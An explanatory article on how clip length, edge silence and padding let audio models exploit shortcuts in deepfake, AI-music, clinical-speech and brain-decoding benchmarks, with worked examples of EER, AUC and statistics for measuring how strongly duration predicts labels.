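# Clip length and other surface cues in audio benchmarks

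## Audio benchmarks, labels and shortcuts

An audio benchmark is a collection of labeled recordings that researchers use to measure how well a computer model performs a listening task. The recordings are usually short files, called clips, and each clip's label is the answer the model should give. In speech deepfake detection, the label is *bona fide* if the recording comes from a human speaker and *spoofed* if it comes from speech synthesis, voice conversion or replay. AI-music detection benchmarks label music as human or generated, and clinical speech benchmarks label speakers as ill or healthy. Some benchmarks also give the model text. In audio question answering, the text is a question, often with answer options. In audio entailment, it is a sentence, called the hypothesis, and the model must judge whether the clip supports it.

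A model can score well on a benchmark without being able to do the task. Suppose that every generated song in a collection lasts ten seconds and every human song lasts four minutes. A program that reads only the clip duration (the length of the file, including any silence) will sort that collection perfectly. Silence at the edges of a clip, background noise, file compression and the wording of a question can also reveal the answer.

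### Splits and baselines

Benchmark designers normally divide their data into three sets. The model learns from the training set, its developers compare settings on the validation set, and the test set stays untouched until the final measurement. For *FakeMusicCaps*, Comanducci, Bestagini and Tubaro (2024) fed the written descriptions of about 5,500 ten-second clips of human music to five music generators, which produced 27,605 clips of the same length. *Explainable Detection of Machine Generated Music and Early Systematic Evaluation* (2024) splits this collection into 64% for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing.

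*IncrementDET* (Du, Li and He, 2026), which presents a detector of AI-generated music, divides its human tracks more finely: 8,800 for fitting the detectors, 2,200 for choosing settings, 2,000 for calibration (setting the score above which a track counts as generated) and 2,000 for testing. It also holds back 815 tracks from two sources not used in training or calibration. These can be used to check whether a detector relies on quirks of the training platforms, which the 2,000 test tracks share because they come from the same platforms.

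A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a model could get without listening to the audio. Random guessing gives the chance level, which is 50% with two labels and 25% on questions with four options. The majority baseline is the score for always giving the most common label, and it can be far higher. *Explainable Detection of Machine Generated Music and Early Systematic Evaluation* counts 5,521 human clips and 27,605 generated ones in FakeMusicCaps, so a program that always answers "generated" is right on 83.3% of them. A detector with 85% accuracy on that collection beats this baseline by only 1.7 percentage points. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, recommends "dummy" estimators for computing such baselines.

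### Accuracy, AUC and equal error rate

Accuracy is the share of clips that the model labels correctly. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A model that always answers "generated" on FakeMusicCaps labels 100% of the generated clips correctly and 0% of the human ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. scikit-learn's `sklearn.metrics.balanced_accuracy_score` is equivalently defined as ordinary accuracy with clips weighted so that each class has the same total weight.

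Both measures need a firm decision on every clip, but most detectors directly produce only a score. In the main track of *ASVspoof 5* (2024), part of a long-running series of spoofed-speech detection challenges, entrants submit a score for each utterance, and a threshold turns it into a decision. A miss rejects a bona fide utterance, and a false alarm accepts a spoofed one. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

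The equal error rate (EER) of a spoofing detector is its error rate at the threshold where the share of bona fide clips it rejects equals the share of spoofed clips it accepts. Suppose a detector scores ten clips, giving higher scores to speech it rates as more likely bona fide. The five bona fide clips score 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and the five spoofed clips score 0.65, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.50, the detector rejects one of the five bona fide clips and accepts one of the five spoofed clips, so the EER is 20%.

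| Threshold | Bona fide clips rejected | Spoofed clips accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.68 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The error rates meet at 0.50, and the EER is 20%. With a finite number of clips they may never meet exactly. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) gives the usual rule for that case: find the threshold where the gap is smallest and average the two rates. If the spoofed clip at 0.05 drops out of the example, the rates at 0.50 become 20% and 25%, and the EER is 22.5%. (That paper treats spoofed speech as the positive class, so its false positives are rejected bona fide clips. The EER comes out the same.)

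An EER of 0% is perfect and 50% is chance. An EER above 50% means the scores are reversed, with spoofed clips mostly scoring higher than bona fide ones.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. The ROC curve plots the share of bona fide clips accepted against the share of spoofed clips accepted as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bona fide clip scores higher than a randomly chosen spoofed one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ten clips above form 25 pairs of one bona fide and one spoofed clip, and the bona fide clip scores higher in 22 of them, which gives an AUC of 0.88.

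Accuracy and EER can lead to very different judgements of the same detector. On the development data of the ASVspoof 5 challenge, one detector in *SZU-AFS Antispoofing System for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024) had an accuracy of 77.25% but an EER of 42.70%, close to the 50% expected from chance. Another had an accuracy of only 54.56% but a slightly better EER of 40.00%. A detector that favours the more common label can reach a respectable accuracy even if its scores barely separate the classes, so an accuracy reported without the class proportions deserves little trust.

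The EER also overstates how well a detector would work in practice, because the evaluator uses the labels to find the threshold, while someone running the detector on new material has to fix it beforehand. Du and colleagues point out that a detector with a low EER may still miss most generated tracks once its threshold is strict enough to avoid wrongly flagging human musicians. They therefore also report the share of generated tracks detected when 5% or 1% of human tracks are wrongly flagged. All of these figures count errors without showing which cues a detector uses, so a detector that relies on synthesis artefacts and one that relies on file length can have the same EER.

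### Surface cues and shortcuts

A surface cue is a property of an audio clip, such as its length or background noise, that a program can measure without doing the intended task. It becomes a shortcut when it predicts the label in a dataset and a model relies on it instead of the intended evidence.

The problem is commonly named after Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching for small involuntary movements in the person asking. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't.

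Writers on the subject use "shortcut", "spurious correlation" and "Clever Hans effect" loosely, and Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, treat them as names from different fields for one phenomenon. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) draws a more useful line. A spurious correlation is a fact about data, and a shortcut exists only once a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Much confusion about benchmarks comes from running together three claims that need separate evidence:

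- The cue predicts the label in this dataset.
- The model uses the cue.
- The cue fails outside the dataset.

*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the distinction for speech deepfakes by separating the intrinsic traces of synthesis, Z, from incidental features of how a particular system produced its files, C. A shortcut dependency requires that C be statistically associated with the label in the training data, and that the model's internal representation still carry information about C once Z is given. If the relation between C and the label changes in new data, performance drops, which the paper calls the "observable symptom, not the definition".

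*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), however, counts a decision rule as a shortcut only if it fails under changed conditions. Under that definition, nobody can call a model's decision rule a shortcut before finding data on which it fails. Leaving failure out of the definition is better for auditing a benchmark, because an investigator can then report a detector's reliance on clip duration as a shortcut even if no such data exist yet.

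Each claim needs different evidence. Counting clips is enough to show that a cue predicts the label. To show that a model uses the cue, researchers have to change the cue, keep the intended evidence the same and check whether the model's outputs change. To show that the model fails outside the dataset, they have to test it on data in which the cue and the label are related differently. A failure on new data does not by itself prove that the model used a shortcut. Rubio and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from domain shift, where new conditions such as an unfamiliar telephone codec degrade almost any model, including one that learned the right features.

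An ordinary test set does not help here, as Geirhos and colleagues illustrate with a toy problem. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape. A random split of one collection puts the same arrangement in the test set, so a network that uses location scores as well as one that uses shape. Collecting more data in the same way does not help either, since the larger collection has the same arrangement.

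In *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) planted a cue in ASVspoof 2019, a standard set of bona fide and spoofed speech. One of their detectors was a Gaussian mixture model, a classical statistical classifier, which they applied to frequency features. Its equal error rate (EER) on the original files was 7.92%. When they ran only the bona fide clips through MP3 compression, in both the training and the test data, the EER fell to 0.00%. When they compressed the bona fide clips for training but the spoofed clips for testing, it rose to 99.99%.

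The experimenters had deliberately made compression predict the label. The near-total reversal shows that the detector relied on traces of compression, even when they predicted the wrong label. A developer who saw only the 0.00% result would have reported that the detector was perfect.

A model won't necessarily rely on a planted cue. When Shim and colleagues adjusted the loudness of one class instead, the same detector's EER stayed between 7.61% and 7.83% when the treatment matched in training and test, and rose only to between 8.44% and 9.00% when the treatment was swapped. The cue may have been weak, since the new loudness levels were random within a wide range, or the detector's features may have carried little of it. The MP3 case is also more extreme than most real datasets, where a cue tends to favour one label without marking every clip. It shows how much a model can rely on a cue,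 but not how much models do so in unaltered benchmarks.

### When length is legitimate evidence

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes sampling-induced correlations, which come from how the data was gathered, from world-induced ones, which also hold outside the dataset. The correlation between waterbirds and water is world-induced, since waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do. A model may use the water as evidence if the task is to classify birds by habitat, but the water is a spurious cue if the task is to recognise birds by their bodies.

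Clip length can also reflect a real symptom. When a patient is recorded describing a picture, a long pause may be a symptom of an illness that makes it harder to find words. Pauses make the recording longer, and a model that responds to them is using information that a clinician would also want.

Hugging Face's *AudioLDM 2*, the documentation for a model that turns text into sound, gives a default output length of 10.24 seconds, which a user can change with a single argument. The code in Facebook Research's *Module audiocraft.models.musicgen* sets a default of 15 seconds for the music generator MusicGen. Clip length becomes a cue only when generated and human clips differ in length. Comanducci and colleagues generated ten-second clips to go with ten-second human clips, so length does not separate the classes inside FakeMusicCaps. Du and colleagues set the generated clips beside longer human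 tracks, which makes length a cue, and then limit every detector to a five-second window.

A benchmark score is normally taken to measure whether a detector can detect from the sound that music is synthetic, and clip length contributes nothing to that. Length is also the easiest cue for a forger to remove. Leading silence, which *Localized Shortcut Removal* (Müller, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) mentions as a predictor of the class in ASVspoof data, raises the same doubt, since anyone can trim a file. If generated files in circulation do tend to have a characteristic length, perhaps a rough filter for today's uploads should still use it.

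In clinical recordings, clip duration reflects more than pausing. A file also gets longer when an interviewer is slow to stop the recorder or when a clinic does not trim its files. If the patients come mainly from a clinic that does not trim, duration mixes a possible symptom with staff habits, and a model that receives only the duration cannot separate the two.

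## How clip length comes to predict a label and how a model reads it

A model can use clip length as a shortcut only if clips with different labels differ in length and that difference survives the processing between the audio file and the model's output. People introduce these differences while assembling a dataset, usually unintentionally, and several common steps in audio models preserve them.

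### Why clips with different labels differ in length

Clip length can predict a label when the classes come from different sources. For their music benchmark, Du and colleagues collected 11,111 human tracks (651 hours) from four music platforms and produced 6,000 tracks (115 hours) with six generators. By those totals, a human track lasts 211 seconds on average and a generated one 69 seconds. Musicians upload whole pieces, while a generator's settings limit the length of its output. The ten-second FakeMusicCaps clips in the same benchmark widen the gap.

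Some generators always produce clips of the same length. *Echoes* (Pascu, Oneata and colleagues, 2026) compiles 4,468 generated tracks from 12 providers. The MusicGen tracks all last 30.00 seconds, the AudioLDM tracks 30.72 and the Stable Audio tracks 180.00. A human recording lasts exactly 30.72 seconds only by chance, so that length reveals both the label and the generator. Comparing average lengths can miss a cue like Stable Audio's, because three minutes is ordinary for a song, but a histogram shows it as a spike.

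MusicGen's output length is adjustable, so its clips last ten seconds in FakeMusicCaps but 30 seconds in Echoes. A detector that learned from FakeMusicCaps to identify generated music by its ten-second length would miss every MusicGen track in Echoes.

Synthetic speech often differs from human recordings in the amount of silence at the start and end of a clip. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) explains that developers usually trim silence from the recordings used to train text-to-speech systems, because pauses of arbitrary length add uncertainty to the training. The resulting systems produce little silence before or after the speech, whereas human recordings normally keep some. Voice conversion starts from a human recording and inherits its silence, according to *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023). This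 cause therefore applies mainly to text-to-speech.

Some sounds last longer than others. *Large-Scale Weakly Labeled Semi-Supervised Sound Event Detection in Domestic Environments* (2018) found that in a collection of household sounds, dog, dish and speech events were short, while frying, vacuum cleaners and electric shavers filled almost the whole clip. Dataset designers can exaggerate such natural differences. *The AeroSonicDB (YPAD-0523) Dataset for Acoustic Detection and Classification of Aircraft* (2023) describes aircraft recordings with a median length of 53 seconds and a minimum of 18. The dataset's designers capped the "silence" recordings, which contain no aircraft, at ten seconds. Any threshold between 10 and 18 seconds therefore perfectly separates the original recordings with aircraft from those without.

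A task can also take one group longer than another. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Speech-based Clinical Depression Screening*, recorded 152 depressed patients and 118 healthy volunteers. In psychiatric interviews, the patients' speech lasted more than three times as long as the volunteers', perhaps because reported symptoms lead to further questions. When reading a set text aloud, the patients produced shorter recordings, which the researchers attributed to fatigue and a wish to stop early. In the Androids Corpus, which Altalhi, Guha and Vinciarelli (2026) used in *Depression Markers in Speech*, the 64 depressed speakers instead had shorter interview speech and longer reading recordings than the 54 controls.

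| Dataset and task | Depressed speakers | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, interview | 242.6 s | 72.1 s |
| Chen and colleagues, chatbot conversation | 302.8 s | 103.4 s |
| Chen and colleagues, reading | 53.1 s | 60.0 s |
| Androids Corpus, interview | 198.8 s | 268.0 s |
| Androids Corpus, reading | 52.9 s | 47.4 s |

A classifier that learned "a long interview means depression" from the first dataset would tend to be wrong on the second. Even when length reflects real behaviour, its relation to the diagnosis depends on the task and how the interviewers ran it.

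### How length reaches the model

Most audio models cut the waveform into short frames and turn each frame into a list of numbers, called a vector. WavLM, a widely used speech model, produces one vector for every 20 milliseconds of audio, so a three-second clip becomes about 150 vectors.

Models usually process clips in batches, and the clips in a batch need a common length. Zero padding adds zero-valued samples to the short clips to reach that length. At 16,000 samples per second, a 2.5-second clip in a four-second window has 40,000 recorded samples and 24,000 zeros. Recorded silence contains faint noise, as Müller and colleagues note, so a long run of exact zeros is easy to recognise. Subtracting the length of that run from the length of the window gives the clip's duration.

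Cutting recordings into short segments does not always stop length from predicting the label. In the aircraft dataset, recordings are split into five-second segments and the remainders are zero-padded. An eight-second silence recording yields one full segment and one padded one, while a 53-second aircraft recording yields ten full segments and one padded one. Padding would then be more common among silence segments, although silence recordings of exactly ten seconds need none.

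Convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the input, are sensitive to padding. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) identified zero padding as the main source of position information in image models. Without the padding, a network did much worse at finding salient objects. In a zero-padded audio clip, the position where the zeros begin gives the clip's length.

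A speech deepfake detector performed much worse when Rubio and colleagues added four seconds of zeros to the start or end of test recordings. This padding was far longer than the silences in the detector's training data, so the drop does not show that the detector had learned to use length.

A model that accepts clips at their natural length needs no padding, but the number of frames then gives the duration directly. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state at each step, so its final state can encode the number of items. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) tested this on text in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*. A classifier given the final state of a recurrent network sorted sentences into eight length ranges with 82% to 87% accuracy, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common range.

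Most current speech and language models are transformers, which process all the items in a sequence together through attention, where each item can draw on the others. Plain attention ignores order, so designers often add an absolute position code, a vector that depends on whether an item is first, second or 300th. In an audio clip the items are frames, and the code on the last frame before any padding gives the clip's length.

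Removing the position codes does not always help. In causal attention, each item can draw only on itself and the items before it. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) showed that causal language models without position codes still represent absolute position, and conjectured that the models infer how many items came before. In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) proposed another mechanism, in which neighbouring items draw on nearly the same predecessors, so their vectors become similar. Of two earlier items, the nearer had the more similar vector about half the time before the first attention layer and mostly more than 80% of the time after it, even in untrained networks. Non-causal attention without position codes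 cannot recover order in this way. Both papers studied text models, but audio models with causal attention have the same structure.

A classifier usually needs one vector per clip, and mean pooling produces it by averaging the vectors of all *T* frames. The result has the same number of entries for any *T*, but its norm (size) can still depend on *T*, because averages of many random values tend to lie closer to their true mean than averages of a few. If the frame vectors were independent and scattered around zero, the expected squared norm of their average would be proportional to 1/*T*, so averaging 400 frames instead of 100 would halve the typical norm.

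Adi and colleagues found this effect in averaged word vectors. A classifier used these vectors to identify a sentence's length range with 45% to 65% accuracy. Accuracy dropped only slightly when they replaced every word with a random one, so the classifier was not mainly recognising words typical of long sentences. Pooled audio vectors also retain length, even though neighbouring audio frames are far from independent, which should weaken the effect. In *Probing the Information Encoded in X-vectors*, Raj, Snyder and colleagues (2019) took vectors from a network that pools the mean and standard deviation over time and was trained only to identify speakers. A small network used these vectors to predict the length of most utterances to within half a second.

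Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, obtained a similar result with mean-pooled WavLM features and no padding. At every layer they tested, a linear model explained 90% to 96% of the variance in clip length, capped at four seconds. WavLM can also encode length in ways other than pooling, so this figure does not isolate the contribution of pooling, but it does show that length information remains after pooling.

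### Why an attention mask does not close every route

Programmers commonly handle padding with an attention mask, which marks the padded positions so that the attention layers ignore them. The mask does not affect steps before those layers.

In WavLM Base, the first of these steps is a convolutional layer with group normalisation. For each of 512 channels, the layer subtracts the mean over time and divides by the standard deviation over time, and both include the padding. Suppose a channel averages zero over the recording and is zero throughout the padding, which fills half the window. The variance over the whole window is then half the variance of the recorded part. The layer therefore divides by a standard deviation too small by a factor of √2, which makes the recorded part's values about 41% larger than they would be without padding, even if the padded half is hidden afterwards.

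Elabid and Arar measured how padding clips to four seconds changes their WavLM features, using 500 randomly chosen training files from ASVspoof 2019. They extracted features from each file with and without padding, then divided the mean absolute difference by the mean absolute value of the unpadded features. At layer 4, this relative deviation was 0.31 for untrimmed audio and 0.44 for audio with the silence trimmed from both ends, which is shorter and needs more padding. An attention mask reduced the figures to 0.15 and 0.34. The deviation also grew with the amount of padding. For trimmed audio without a mask, it was about 0.20 for files with less than a second of padding and about 0.94 for files with more than three seconds.

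These large changes to the features had little effect on detection. In the two configurations the researchers compared, padding changed the EER on ASVspoof 2019 from 1.48% to 1.23% and from 6.44% to 6.42%. A classifier given only the amount of padding had an EER between 41.6% and 48.9%, not far from chance. Length was easy to read from the features but predicted the label poorly in this data. The same features could give a model a strong shortcut in a dataset where the classes differ more in length.

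Masking also leaves the position codes unchanged, so a model can infer the length of the clip from the code of the last unmasked frame.

### Length cues in decoding speech from brain recordings

The clearest demonstration of these routes comes from research on decoding brain signals. *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines models that try to work out what a person is hearing from electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp, or magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields outside the head. The study is relevant to audio benchmarks because it isolates each route by which length leaks. The researchers replaced the brain recordings with random Gaussian noise but kept the timing annotations, so any success above chance had to come from timing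 or from regularities in the text.

The first cue was word duration. In the word-retrieval task, a model ranks 50 or 250 candidate words. Balanced top-10 accuracy is how often the correct word ranks in the top ten, with each word counting equally, so chance is 20% with 50 candidates and 4% with 250. Existing systems cut a three-second window around the true start of each word and join the windows of consecutive words. Two consecutive windows share 2.7 seconds of signal if the second word starts 0.3 seconds after the first, but only 2.2 seconds if it starts 0.8 seconds after. A model can therefore estimate each word's duration by finding where one window repeats the other, even if the signal is noise.

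With this cue available, noise reached a balanced top-10 accuracy of 63.2%, compared with 63.7% for brain recordings. Zhang and colleagues then filled each window with a repeated number, the duration of its word. Accuracy on these duration-only inputs averaged 60.9% with 50 candidates and 29.8% with 250. When every window contained the same value, accuracy fell to 21.6% and 4.4%, close to chance.

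The duration-only result shows that word duration is enough for high scores. It does not show that the models extract duration from the overlap, because the researchers supplied duration directly. To test this, they shifted each window randomly by up to two seconds in either direction, so that the overlap no longer matched the word's duration. Accuracy fell markedly for both brain recordings and noise.

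The second cue was the number of words in a sentence. Some models turn each word's window into one vector and pass all of a sentence's vectors to a transformer, so the number of vectors equals the number of words. Knowing this number narrows the possible words, because a one-word sentence is often "yes" or "okay". The researchers kept the two-second random shifts to weaken the duration cue, and noise still did about as well as brain recordings. When they regrouped the same brain inputs into sequences of 50 consecutive words, accuracy fell from 28.2% to 15.2%. Regrouping also puts words from different sentences side by side, which might account for part of the drop but doesn't explain the noise result.

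The third cue was sentence duration, which the models received through absolute position codes. The models padded sentences to a common length and masked the padding, but the position code on the last real frame still revealed the duration. The models output phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. The phoneme error rate is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the output, divided by the length of the correct sequence, so 0 is perfect.

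Whether memorising clip durations helped a model depended on how the researchers split the data. In the cross-sentence split, the test sentences did not appear in training, and models did poorly with both brain recordings and noise. Knowing the durations of the training sentences is of little use for a new sentence. In the cross-subject split, the test participants were new but had heard the same sentences as the training participants, so a model could recognise a sentence by its duration and produce the phonemes it had memorised. With absolute position codes, the phoneme error rate was 0.244 for noise and 0.362 for brain recordings, so the models did better without any brain data. A simpler model showed the same pattern. Splitting by person is a sensible precaution against recognising individuals, but it did nothing to stop models from recognising sentences by their duration.

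Zhang and colleagues accept that word and sentence durations are useful information, but they count them as shortcuts because a practical decoder would have to find word and sentence boundaries from the brain signal, which current methods do badly. Their detectors found, on average, 60.9% of true word onsets and 51.2% of true sentence onsets.

The corrected protocol removes all three cues. It takes word windows at regular 1.5-second intervals, gives the transformer a fixed number of vectors, and cuts continuous recordings into ten-second segments for sentence decoding. Under this protocol, brain recordings had little or no advantage over noise in word retrieval on two of the three datasets, and a small advantage on the third, LibriBrain. In sentence decoding, error rates stayed high and brain recordings did not consistently outperform noise. Brain recordings may still contain more usable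 information than these models extracted, particularly as the new tasks are harder, but the earlier scores are not evidence that they do.

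## Measuring how well length predicts the label

Many steps in an audio model preserve clip length, so a dataset designer should assume that a model can detect it and should measure how well it predicts the label. This measurement needs only the files and their labels, so the designer can do it before training any model.

### The duration table

The designer computes each clip's duration by dividing its number of samples by the sampling rate, preferably using the files as a model will receive them, because trimming or conversion can change their length. The designer then draws a histogram of durations for each label, separately for the training, validation and test sets. If the histograms differ between labels, a model could use duration as a cue. Comparing the sets shows whether a rule learned in training would still work in testing.

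*BabelFake* (2026), a benchmark of real and manipulated videos of people speaking five languages, plots the distribution of clip lengths for its real and fake videos. Most clips last between 5 and 15 seconds, and the two distributions look similar because the manipulations largely preserve the timing of the source recordings. Curves that look similar can still differ enough to help a model, so the designer should also count the real and fake clips at each length.

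The designer divides the clip durations into bins and counts how many clips in each bin have each label. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 clips, half of them positive (generated music, for example), and the designer sorts them into short, medium and long.

| Duration bin | Positive | Negative | Total | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90 | 210 | 300 | 30% |
| Medium | 200 | 200 | 400 | 50% |
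| Long | 210 | 90 | 300 | 70% |
| All clips | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |

The short bin has too few positive clips and the long bin has too many. These differences cancel in the bottom row, where the dataset looks perfectly balanced, so the overall proportion doesn't show whether length predicts the label. Equal label proportions within every bin would remove the pattern.

### Statistics for the strength of the cue

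The easiest statistic to interpret is the accuracy of the best rule that sees only the bin. This rule gives every clip the more common label in its bin, so its accuracy is the sum of the larger label counts divided by the number of clips:

accuracy = (210 + 200 + 210) / 1,000 = 62%

Always giving the same answer would score 50%, while a rule that uses only clip length scores 62%. A model that scores 65% on this dataset is therefore little better than the length rule.

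This statistic can miss a cue when one label dominates. About 90% of the clips in the ASVspoof 5 training set are spoofed. If spoofed clips were the majority in every length bin, the most accurate rule would always answer "spoofed" and only match the majority baseline, even if the bona fide share rose from 2% in one bin to 40% in another. Choosing and scoring the rule by balanced accuracy solves this problem.

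The AUC of duration treats the clip's length as if it were a detector's score and counts ties as half:

AUC = P(positive longer) + ½ × P(equal length)

The example has 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs of one positive and one negative clip. In 128,100 pairs the positive clip is in the longer bin, and in 77,800 both clips are in the same bin. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of (128,100 + 38,900) / 250,000 = 0.668. With real data, the designer should use durations in seconds, which produce few ties and require no choice of bins. An AUC of 0.332 would be just as informative, but would mean that positive clips tend to be shorter.

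The AUC detects only a consistent trend, where positives become more common or less common as clips get longer. Suppose that 70% of the short clips, 20% of the medium clips and 70% of the long clips were positive. Half of the 1,000 clips would still be positive and the AUC would be exactly 0.5, yet predicting the more common label in each bin would be 74% accurate.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance compares cumulative distributions. For a duration *t*, let *F*₊(*t*) be the share of positive clips that last at most *t*, and *F*₋(*t*) the same share for negative clips. The distance is the largest gap between them:

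*D* = max over *t* of |*F*₊(*t*) − *F*₋(*t*)|

In the example, 18% of positive clips and 42% of negative clips are short, a gap of 0.24. The shares that are short or medium are 58% and 82%, which is the same gap, so *D* is 0.24. The best single cut-off on duration has a balanced accuracy of (1 + *D*) / 2, here 62%. Using durations in seconds could give a larger *D* if the gap peaks inside a bin.

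The chi-square statistic compares the observed count *O* in each cell of the table with the count *E* that would occur if length and label were unrelated:

χ² = sum over cells of (*O* − *E*)² / *E*, where *E* = row total × column total / *N*

If length and label were unrelated, the expected counts would be 150 positive and 150 negative clips in each of the short and long bins. The observed counts in these four cells each differ from the expected count by 60, so each cell contributes 60² / 150 = 24. The medium cells contribute nothing, so χ² is 96. A table with *r* rows and *c* columns has (*r* − 1) × (*c* − 1) degrees of freedom, which is two here. With no relationship between length and label, a value of 96 or more would occur less than once in 10²⁰ datasets.

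Chi-square grows with the size of the dataset, so a large value may reflect a weak cue in a huge collection. Cramér's V removes that effect:

*V* = √(χ² / (*N* × (min(*r*, *c*) − 1)))

Cramér's *V* runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. In the example, χ² is 96 for 1,000 clips, so *V* = √(96 / 1,000) = 0.31. With the same label shares in 100,000 clips, χ² would be 9,600 and *V* would still be 0.31.

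Mutual information measures how much uncertainty about the label disappears once the bin is known. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a label *Y* is *H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* runs over the label proportions, and the mutual information with the bin *B* is

*I*(*B*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *B*)

Two equally common labels have an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy is still 1 bit in the medium bin but falls to 0.881 bits in the short and long bins. The average over all clips is 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.929 bits, so the mutual information is 0.071 bits. The 12-point gain in accuracy comes from the same table, even though 0.071 bits looks negligible.

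For a dataset with two labels, the bin table and the AUC are usually enough. Chi-square and mutual information are more useful with three labels, as in some audio entailment datasets, because the AUC and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance can compare only two labels at a time.

*Data AUDIT* (2023), a method for auditing image datasets, measures an attribute's utility by its mutual information with the label. It also measures detectability, or how well a model can predict the attribute from the data itself, and treats an attribute with both properties as a potential shortcut. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) extends the method to other kinds of data and ranks attributes on both measures. A model that receives whole audio files can almost certainly detect clip duration, but it may not be able to if the designer crops or pads them.

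### Bin width and small bins

Wide duration bins can hide a cue. For example, some generated tracks in Echoes last exactly 180.00 seconds, but a bin from 120 to 240 seconds would mix them with human songs. Listing the most frequent exact durations, with the share of each label, reveals these repeated durations.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because they contain too few clips to give reliable shares. The standard error of a label share *p* in a bin of *n* clips is

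SE = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

For the short bin in the example, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 300), or 2.6 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of 30% give a range from about 25% to 35%, well away from 50%. In a bin of ten clips with a true share of 50%, the standard error is 16 points, and the chance that at least seven clips have the same label is 34%. The formula also assumes that the clips are independent. If a designer has cut 30 segments from each recording, it is safer to use the number of recordings for *n* than the number of segments.

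Small bins also inflate most of the summary statistics. Suppose a designer divides 1,000 clips into 100 bins of ten and labels each clip by coin flip, so length is unrelated to the label. The expected results are almost the same as in the worked example, where length is a real cue.

| Statistic | Worked example, 3 bins | Random labels, 100 bins |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best rule | 62% | about 62% |
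| Chi-square | 96 | about 99 |
| Cramér's V | 0.31 | about 0.31 |
| Mutual information | 0.071 bits | about 0.076 bits |
| AUC | 0.668 | about 0.5 |

The best rule does well on random labels because the designer chooses each bin's answer after seeing the labels and then scores it on the same clips. To fix this, the designer can choose the answers on the training set and score them on the validation set, where the rule's accuracy would fall to about 50%. Chi-square can also distinguish the two cases if the designer accounts for the degrees of freedom. For unrelated labels, a value near 99 is typical in 100 bins, which have 99 degrees of freedom, but almost impossible in two bins. For the other statistics, the designer can shuffle the labels a thousand times, recompute the statistic each time and check whether the real value is unusual compared with the shuffled ones.

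A designer who tests 20 bins separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. A single chi-square test of the whole table is a better first step. If individual bins matter, dividing the 5% by the number of bins keeps the overall risk at or below 5%. With 20 bins, a bin's share then has to differ from the overall proportion by about three standard errors instead of two. The designer should also fix the bin edges before looking at the labels, since anyone who keeps moving them will eventually find a striking bin.

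### Why silence needs its own histograms

A clip's duration is the sum of its speech and silence, so differences in the two can cancel out. A bona fide clip with four seconds of speech and one second of silence is as long as a spoofed clip with five seconds of speech and no silence. Elabid and Arar's padding experiment showed that, in ASVspoof 2019, the amount of padding needed to fill a four-second window was a poor guide to the label. But earlier work they summarise found that the length of the leading silence alone predicts the label well above chance.

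A designer therefore needs separate histograms for the time before speech begins, the silence after it ends and perhaps the total silence. A voice activity detector, which marks the parts of a recording that contain speech, can supply these measurements.

Rubio and colleagues extracted eleven properties of each clip in several ASVspoof datasets. For each property, they calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its distributions in bona fide and spoofed clips. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and it equals the mutual information between the property and the label when both labels have equal weight. In ASVspoof 2019, properties related to silence separated the labels strongly in both the training and the evaluation data. In the ASVspoof 5 evaluation data, they barely separated the labels. However, adding the ASVspoof 5 training data to the 2019 training data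 increased the separation in training, because silence also differed between bona fide and spoofed clips in the new training data.

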